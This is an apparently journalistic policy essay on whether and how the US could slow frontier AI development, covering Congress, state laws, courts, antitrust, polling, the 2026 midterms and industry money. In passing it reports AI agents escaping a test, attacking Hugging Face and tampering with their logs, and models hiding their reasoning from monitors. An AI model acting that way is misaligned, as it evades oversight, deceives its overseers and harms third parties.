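In September the most likely candidate was a bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks, report them and take steps to prevent harm, according to KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026). Lawyers call the obligation to take such steps a *duty of care*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposal to let the commerce secretary require a company to prove it was taking reasonable precautions. Negotiators also discussed a role for federal courts, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI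 firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026), and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

The power to block a model matters most for the pace of AI. A company can comply with a reporting requirement and still release its next model on schedule. If officials could block a model until the company fixed a problem, they could delay individual releases, but the company could keep training models unless the law covered training too.

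Gold (2026) reported on September 11 that the senators could not agree on how far to go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and the senators might not introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement harder, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

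Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders that month for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would require developers of the largest models to join an Energy Department testing program. A company that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day.

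Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the draft would not require outside evaluators to have a license, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would find that test hard to meet, because the worst dangers are often uncertain until after a release. The principles Amodei published in November go further by letting the government block risky training.

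Other members want Congress to organize itself before it regulates AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, has proposed a bipartisan Senate committee on AI with subpoena power, as Basu notes, which the Senate could create by itself. Slotkin's joint committee would need both chambers, but they could create it by a resolution that doesn't go to the president. In the House, two Democrats and a Republican are starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which can promote bills but has no power to compel anyone.

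### The new Congress and the veto

Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its term ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Thune will lose his power to decide what the Senate votes on, and Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand documents and testimony from AI companies without Trump's approval.

Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that she expects Congress to act on safety and sees bipartisan support for independent testing and for reports on safety incidents. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, is more skeptical. He responded to Amodei's promise to take part in the coming debate by saying that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them.

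A bill also needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Trump wants to sign, such as the annual defense bill. That might work for testing and reporting requirements, but Trump would probably go without a defense bill for a while rather than accept a pause.

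### State laws and the fight to override them

States have gone further than Congress. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and describe their safety tests when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days and warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

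The law's definitions leave some gaps. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tampered with their logs, so the clause might apply, but a company's lawyers could argue otherwise.

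New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires similar safety plans and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a similar ban in 2024. Neither state can now stop a company from training or releasing a model on the grounds that it is too dangerous, though both legislatures have been willing to ban such releases.

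The industry's supporters want Congress to replace state laws with a single national rule, a step lawyers call *preemption*. In 2025 the House voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Trump then tried to curb state laws without Congress. His December 2025 order created a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considers burdensome.

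An executive order cannot cancel a state law. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that it conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, for instance because it burdens trade between states. The trade argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though most of the farms it affected were in other states.

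Congress can override state laws if it has the votes, and the Senate draft that Stan describes would have done so. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies and others in asking Senate leaders to let states go beyond any federal standard. The groups want the government to set binding rules and require independent audits. Anthropic's leaked draft would also override some state laws, but the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

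Preemption could speed AI up or slow it down, depending on what replaces the state laws. A weak federal law that overrode California's would leave companies with fewer duties than they have now, while a strong one would cover companies in all 50 states, including any that moved to avoid California's rules.

### Local power over data centers

Cities and counties decide where developers may build data centers, though they cannot regulate models. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data center applications for a year after residents objected to a large project. Coweta and Douglas counties in Georgia adopted shorter moratoriums that year to allow time to write zoning rules.

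These halts have fairly strong legal support. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. States can also regulate how data centers use the power grid. A 2025 Texas law requires large new data centers to be able to cut their electricity use in an emergency so that homes keep their power.

A company that cannot build a data center in one county can usually build in another, and the federal government can offer its own land, where local zoning mostly doesn't apply. Local moratoria can delay new computing power and make it more expensive. They would cause a national slowdown only if so many places adopted them that companies ran out of sites with enough electricity, and even then existing data centers could keep training models.

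### What courts would allow

Courts cannot start a slowdown, but they would decide whether one imposed by someone else could stand. An agency that tried to impose one under an old law would probably lose in court. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear permission from Congress before they make decisions of vast economic and political importance. Two years later it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. The Commerce Department therefore could not simply announce that a decades-old statute lets it license frontier models.

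A company could also argue that a halt violated its freedom of speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for a trained model, which is mostly billions of numbers that nobody can read. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the First Amendment protects models. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

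Even if training a model counted as speech, Congress could probably restrict it for a good enough reason. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, largely on national security grounds. A pause aimed at what models can do, rather than at the opinions in their output, would also have a reasonable chance of being upheld.

Reporting rules might be more vulnerable to court challenges than they look. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. SB 53 requires more factual information, such as test results and incidents, so it should be easier to defend.

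### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Each company may slow down on its own, as OpenAI has done twice this year. A company's directors have wide legal discretion to put safety ahead of short-term profit, and shareholders would find it hard to win a lawsuit over a pause. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that the company's safety committee could halt the release of a model.

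An agreement between competitors is riskier. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised one another to wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, prosecutors could say the companies had agreed to hold back their products. The worst violations are crimes punishable by up to ten years in prison. Customers who prove that an illegal agreement harmed them can collect three times their losses.

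Good intentions are a weak defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly engineered buildings and bridges. The justices held that defendants could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow development would have to make a similar argument.

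The nearest precedent for a pact to slow a technology is from 1969, when the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies could argue that they would be delaying something dangerous, whereas the carmakers delayed a device that protected people. A judge might sympathize, but relying on that would be a large risk for a company.

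Much of what the companies want to do is probably already legal. They can develop common safety tests, warn one another about dangerous behavior and host outside evaluators. They can also lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, because the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. The meetings planned under the White House accord should be legal as long as the companies discuss how to test models and not when to release them.

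The government could reduce the antitrust risk of further cooperation between companies. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not plan to sue over a proposed agreement, though a state or a customer could still sue. The Defense Production Act offers more protection. It lets a president sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors for national defense, and companies that follow the agreement get a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

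Those suppliers were trying to deliver more masks and ventilators, so an agreement to hold back AI would be a new use of the law. But the act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, which AI agents could attack. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private deal and a much smaller one to a deal the president supports.

### Who could order a general slowdown now

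No official could order every company to slow down tomorrow and be confident of winning in court. O'Connor told Newsweek it was uncertain whether a legal mechanism for a federally mandated slowdown exists. She is right about existing law, but Congress could create one. It can regulate business that crosses state lines, which plainly includes building AI models to sell across the country. A statute could set the same limit for every company, let an agency enforce it and protect the companies from antitrust suits. Only Congress has secure legal authority to do all of this, and while Trump is president, it would need his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

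Trump could act sooner, with less legal authority. He could sponsor an agreement under the Defense Production Act and use export licenses and federal contracts to encourage companies to join. He got the leaders of most frontier companies to sign the accord together, so such an agreement might cover most of the American frontier within months. A company that refused could keep training. If he ordered it to stop, he would be relying on laws Congress wrote for other purposes, and a judge could block him quickly. Judge Lin first blocked the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued.

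Trump doesn't want a general slowdown. Unless he changes his mind, the only way to impose one on every American company before January 2029 is a law with enough Republican support to override his veto.

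## What Americans want, in polls, elections and deliberation

Republicans in Congress would have to break with Trump to pass such a law, but many of their voters think AI is moving too fast. Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026. Four gave results by party, and in three of those, most Republicans held this view.

### Four polls from the fall

Pollsters conducted four of the five polls within three weeks in September and October, after the summer's incidents and Amodei's call for pacing. Two of them asked people about how fast AI is developing. *The Economist* and the polling firm YouGov asked, "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked whether AI technology in the United States was developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right rate.

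The other two polls asked what American AI companies should do. Quinnipiac University asked whether companies "should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated," slow down until then, keep the current pace, or move faster. CBS News and YouGov asked whether companies should stop AI research and development, slow it down, keep the current pace, or speed it up.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
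|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | October 2–5; 1,381 registered voters (±3.4 points) | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% | 74% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28; 2,140 adults (±2.9) | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% | — |
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27; 1,202 adults (±3.5) | Stop (30%) or slow down (47%) | 77% | — | — | — |
| CBS/YouGov | September 16–18; 2,051 adults (±2.5) | Stop (12%) or slow down (43%) | 55% | 68% | 41% | 58% |

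AP-NORC counted independents who lean toward a party as members of that party, and Quinnipiac did not publish a party split for its question. In all four polls, no more than 8% of people wanted AI to go faster.

Most Republicans told the first two pollsters that AI was moving too fast, but only 41% told CBS that companies should stop or slow down. A parent can think AI is arriving in schools too quickly without wanting OpenAI to do less research, and a voter can dislike the pace but worry more about China. A Republican senator who voted for a slowdown would therefore have less support from the party's voters than the "too fast" figures suggest.

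### How the wording changes the answer

In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% of Americans would stop or slow AI development, compared with 55% in CBS's. Sampling error alone can't explain the 22-point gap, because the margin of error for the difference is about 4 points. Most of the gap comes from people who would stop development, who made up 30% of Quinnipiac's sample and 12% of CBS's. The shares who would slow it were nearly the same.

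Quinnipiac's phrase "until their safety can be evaluated" probably accounts for much of the difference. It presents stopping as a temporary pause for safety checks, and it makes keeping the current pace sound like approving unchecked systems. CBS's option to stop had no condition or end date, so it sounded more like a ban. Quinnipiac also asked about "powerful AI systems," while CBS asked about AI research in general, which people might associate with new medicines.

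The wording may not be the only cause. Quinnipiac interviews people by phone, while YouGov surveys an online panel. Sanders and Casar also introduced their bill in the week between the two polls. To isolate the effect of the wording, a pollster would have to give each version to a random half of the same sample.

Supporters and opponents of slowing AI development can each find poll results that favor their position. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports in its headline that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which is accurate for its own poll. Someone who opposes any slowdown could cite the 44% in the same poll who would keep the current pace or speed up. In Quinnipiac's poll, those two groups total 19%.

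Support for a pause also depends on whether people are offered a milder option. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it is safe. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an alternative, only 30% chose to stop. Many people who say they support a pause would probably accept a slowdown instead.

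Questions about regulation show a similar pattern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an August survey that made people choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. A large majority still chose strict regulation, by 59% to 25%, and this result is a fairer guide to how people feel when reminded of the case for minimal regulation.

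### Opinion before the summer's incidents

Americans were wary of AI long before any AI agents escaped from a test. In July 2023, 72% told YouGov they wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023). The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors regulation, sponsored that poll, but news organizations' polls three years later found similar results.

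Polls that repeat a question are a better guide to change. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. In late September, after the incidents, it was 53%. Most of the increase therefore came before the incidents, although a question about daily life might not measure fear of a cyberattack on a software company.

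Worry about jobs is a more likely cause. In the March edition of *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% of respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. Gallup found that attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, most sharply among young adults, who have the most reason to worry about entry-level jobs.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed mostly the same people twice, in late winter and early summer. The share who opposed a new data center in their area rose from 49% to 61%, while views of AI's overall effect on the country hardly changed. In the second survey, 68% of respondents and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

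People can want AI to slow down without wanting to be rid of it. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a University of Wisconsin survey from October 2025, 61% supported research involving AI, and only about a quarter agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits. The survey described AI with examples such as self-driving cars and music recommendations, so it is weak evidence of attitudes toward superintelligence. Annenberg also found that 57% expected AI to help medical research and 16% expected it to harm that research.

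Many Americans share the pause movement's fears. A Quinnipiac poll found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% named people using AI to harm humanity and 33% named AI agents acting on their own. Americans might therefore care as much about who can use a powerful model as about when a company trains it.

### Who people want in charge

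Americans agree much less about who should control AI than about how fast it should develop. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should regulate AI, and 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Another 11% chose the president, and about one in ten wanted no regulation. The poll's margin of error was 3 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

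This result also depends on the choices people had. When Annenberg offered only the federal government and the states, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states and a third weren't sure. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations all ranked above the companies, which came fourth. Fox's list had no scientists or regulatory agencies, so some people who chose the industry may have wanted technical knowledge.

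They were probably not expressing confidence in AI executives. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. In May, 78% told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to use the technology to give themselves more power.

Many Americans also doubt that elected officials can handle AI well. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) cites a January Fox News poll in which 63% lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly. In AP-NORC's fall poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. But 39% trusted neither party to do a good job, compared with 23% who trusted the Democrats and 21% who trusted the Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats in the new Congress therefore can't assume that people who disapprove of Trump's handling of AI have confidence in them.

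*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, in which voters in both parties said the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Pollsters conducted it for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who helped write the state's RAISE Act and whom the AI industry had spent heavily to keep out of Congress. Few people would choose billionaires over the public, and choosing the public leaves open whether it should act through Congress, a referendum or some other body. Voters also ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, a finding that is more informative but less convenient for Bores's group.

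### Choosing between caution and China

Trump refuses to slow AI down mainly because of China, so the most useful poll question would be a choice between caution and America's lead. Fox came close to asking this in its December 2025 poll. About 8 in 10 voters favored developing AI carefully to manage its risks, while 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans, men and voters over 65 were more willing than others to advance rapidly, but a majority of each group still chose caution.

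However, the question made caution too easy to choose because it mentioned China only in the option to go fast. Respondents could pick the careful approach without accepting that China might take the lead. Support would probably fall from 80% if the careful option included that risk, but a majority could still choose it.

AP-NORC asked instead how important various goals should be to the government. About 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Around half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The parties differed more over competing with other countries than over human control. Respondents rated control higher than innovation or competition,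 but they did not have to choose between these goals.

Annenberg's result on China is harder to interpret. Only 5% expected AI to have a positive effect on "U.S. competition with China" over the next decade, 43% expected a negative one, and 30% weren't sure. Some of the 43% may have thought China would win, a belief Trump could cite to argue for speed. Others may have thought the rivalry would become more dangerous, which supporters of a treaty could cite to argue for restraint.

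### What people think after discussing it

Many people who answer these polls have never had a reason to think hard about AI policy. A *deliberative poll* is designed to show what they would think if they had. Organizers survey a random sample, give participants briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

A control group answers the surveys but doesn't join the discussions, so researchers can subtract changes caused by other things, such as the news. Suppose support for a rule rose from 50% to 65% among participants and from 50% to 53% in the control group. The estimated effect of deliberation would be 15 − 3 = 12 points.

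Opinions can change a lot during deliberation. When Texas power companies held several deliberative polls in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

Stanford researchers applied the method to AI in October 2025. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a national sample of 202 people and a Colorado sample of 52, with control groups of 273 and 67. The margin of error is about 7 points for the national sample and about 14 for the Colorado sample, which was too small to give more than a rough picture of opinion in the state.

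Participants discussed the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law, which covers software that helps decide things like who gets a job or an apartment. They considered consumers' rights and what the law should require of the companies that build or use these systems. The law doesn't address generative AI or how fast companies should build frontier models, so a participant could want strict rules for landlords' software and still want OpenAI to move as fast as possible.

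Deliberation about frontier AI could make people more willing to wait, after learning how OpenAI's agents escaped their test, or less willing, after learning that Chinese companies are only months behind. The fall polls measured opinion before most people had weighed those facts against each other.

### What the midterms decided

Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against data centers, won control of Congress on November 3. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers contributed to their victories. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Republican Senator Jon Husted, whom he had called "the face of data centers." In Texas, the new Democratic senator, James Talarico, had promised to end a data center sales tax exemption projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

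Voters had bigger concerns than AI, though. About 4 in 10 named the economy as the country's top issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes much of the Republicans' loss to exasperation with Trump.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Most people who opposed having one nearby voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans. The issue may have decided some close races, but the Democrats' victory is weak evidence of a mandate to slow AI down.

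Local ballot measures gave voters a more direct say. Voters in ten states voted on 41 measures about data centers, and data centers lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). More than half of the measures were in Ohio. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and others, including Granville and Piqua, banned all data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

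Such measures tend to appear where opponents are already organized, so 40 out of 41 overstates how one-sided the country is. But support is also low nationally. In Annenberg's summer survey, only 14% of Americans supported a new data center in their area, and 54% of Republicans opposed one.

These votes are fair evidence of what voters think about building data centers nearby, but much weaker evidence of what they think about frontier AI. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, points to electricity costs, land use and local control as the main concerns. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac listed only those three reasons, so its figures can't show how many people also wanted to stop AI itself. A company that paid for its own power might win over some of these voters without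 slowing its AI development.

### The industry's money

AI companies and investors tried to shape the new Congress through *super PACs*, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. These super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

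The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI's president therefore backed opposite sides of the campaign, though both companies signed the same White House accord in September.

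Their biggest fight was over Bores, who ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Despite that support, he finished second to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters wanted light regulation.

In the general election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Public First described the national results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts." But most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, including Public First's. The results look more like a bad year for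 Republicans than a judgment on AI regulation.

The AI industry's losses look even larger in figures that include cryptocurrency companies. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side the two industries backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Crypto accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million spent, so these results mostly reflect crypto's failures.

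Super PACs can also improve their records by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. The crypto network Fairshake advertised wins in 86 of 93 races, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

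White argues that crypto's influence in Congress depends heavily on lawmakers' fear of its money, and that this fear should now fade. Fear of AI money could fade too. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. The group's donors could easily replace what they spent, but members of Congress who want to regulate AI now have several examples of candidates who won despite that spending.

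## Who should decide

When Fox News asked voters who should regulate AI, no answer reached 30%. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals. Even a clear majority would not show that its choice should regulate AI, because people can trust someone who knows too little or has too much to gain.

Five candidates have serious supporters: the AI companies, the president, Congress, an expert agency, and ordinary citizens chosen by lot. The same tests apply to each of them:

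- *Consent.* Did the people who will live with the decision agree to let this person or body make it, and can they take the power away?
- *Knowledge.* Does the decider know what the models can do?
- *Speed.* Can it act before the next model makes its decision out of date?
- *Independence.* Can it decide without gaining or losing money from the answer?
- *Reversal.* If it gets the answer wrong, will it notice, and can it change course?

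### The companies

AI companies see the models before anyone else. They can also act at once, as OpenAI did when it stopped training its most capable models in September. A regulator would have needed weeks to learn what had happened.

Jensen Huang thinks companies already have enough reason to act responsibly. "The market forces are already there. We don't need any new laws," he said this fall. Representative Jamie Raskin and former representative Tom Malinowski, both Democrats, quote him and disagree in *‘We the People’ Must Write the Rules for AI* (2026). Huang has a point about customers, who will leave a company whose agent wrecks their database. But markets work badly when the damage falls on someone who isn't a customer, as it did when agents attacked Hugging Face, which had not bought them.

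The companies do worst on consent. Sam Altman recently said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Altman is probably right that any useful technology does some harm, but knowing how a model works doesn't entitle him to decide how much harm other people should accept. His company doesn't formally claim that right. In June it published a blueprint for federal rules titled "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI," which Khan (2026) examines provision by provision in a commentary of the same name.

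The companies' knowledge is also less reassuring than it sounds, because much of it belongs to employees who don't make the decisions. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. These people say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Researchers have found these models difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

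Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others would stop training new models. The companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. These sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so nobody outside the companies can tell how common their view is.

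OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when that was costly, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Keeping models internal would also make it harder for the public to judge the companies' decisions, since a company could use its best model to build the next one without customers or legislators seeing either.

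### Can outsiders keep the companies honest?

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem, but Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, doubts they can. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but says his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions," since it did not lead him to delay selling shares. Karpf also thinks each part of Amodei's September plan would benefit Anthropic.

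Karpf's best argument is that pay threatens evaluators' independence. He keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works beside those employees and has the same skills, but earns a fifth as much, will eventually apply to join them, while one who earns as much as they do probably depends on funders with a stake in Anthropic. Bank supervisors can rely on the threat of large government fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

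METR's record so far is better than this comparison suggests. It has reported unflattering findings about both companies, including that OpenAI's agents had tampered with their logs and that Anthropic's research had roughly doubled in speed. Amodei also answered part of the criticism in November by calling for a law requiring embedded evaluators, but Karpf's objection to letting the industry shape its own regulation still applies to that law. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, likewise wants AI labs to make decisions in the public interest, but he doesn't think self-regulation alone is enough.

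Two weeks after Karpf's essay, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details.

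The three fired researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and that this communication was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on October 8, the three denied leaking concerns about how well people could monitor Astra, a new OpenAI model, and said the firings had made colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI answered that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

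Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and many employers would fire someone for reading an executive's email without permission. But whichever account is true, the dispute shows a weakness in company control. OpenAI decides how fast to build, which employees may tell outsiders about the results, and whether those employees broke the rules. A government department in that position would at least have to answer to a court or a legislature.

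### The president

Trump's claim that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs has a more serious version. If advanced AI could decide a war, the pace of its development is partly a military question, and the president commands the armed forces. The president and vice president are also the only officials whom voters across the whole country help elect. The president can see intelligence on Chinese models that companies and voters can't, and can act on it within hours. In 1788 Alexander Hamilton defended giving executive power to one person because that person could act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch."

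This is a good argument for presidential power in an emergency. If AI agents were shutting down the electrical grid, a committee would be poorly suited to lead the response. The argument is weaker for letting a president set the pace of AI over several years. Intelligence reports might show how close China is, but they can't establish how much danger Americans should accept to stay ahead. The Constitution divides decisions about war in a similar way, giving Congress the power to declare war and the president the power to direct the fighting.

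Winning an election also gives a president only weak consent to act on AI, because voters choose one person to handle hundreds of issues. A president's independence from AI companies depends heavily on who holds the office. Kornbluh (2026) notes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Trump recently called a pardon for Huang "always an option." A president who might pardon the head of a company is badly placed to tell the public that the company's products are safe.

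Presidents can reverse good decisions as quickly as mistakes. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule on his first day back in office. A company deciding whether to spend money on compliance, or a Chinese official deciding whether to trust an American promise, would have to consider who might win the next election.

### Congress

Raskin and Malinowski want laws because they think businesses have long policed themselves badly. They write that self-regulation never stopped companies from selling rotten meat, conspiring against competitors or cheating workers out of wages. They believe the diversion of Nvidia chips to China should rule out self-regulation for AI.

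The meat example supports Raskin and Malinowski's case better than the chip example does. Export controls on chips were already binding, and both men accuse Trump administration regulators of apparent connivance. If they are right, the chips reached China because officials failed to enforce a democratic rule, and another law would help only if it were better enforced. Raskin serves in Congress and Malinowski used to, so both also have a natural interest in its power.

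Still, Congress has the best claim to the public's consent. Its members come from every state, debate in public and vote on the record. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI policy will last only if both parties write it. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) think only legislation can restore Americans' trust in AI, and in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* they call for the people who create, use and are affected by AI to have a voice in the rules.

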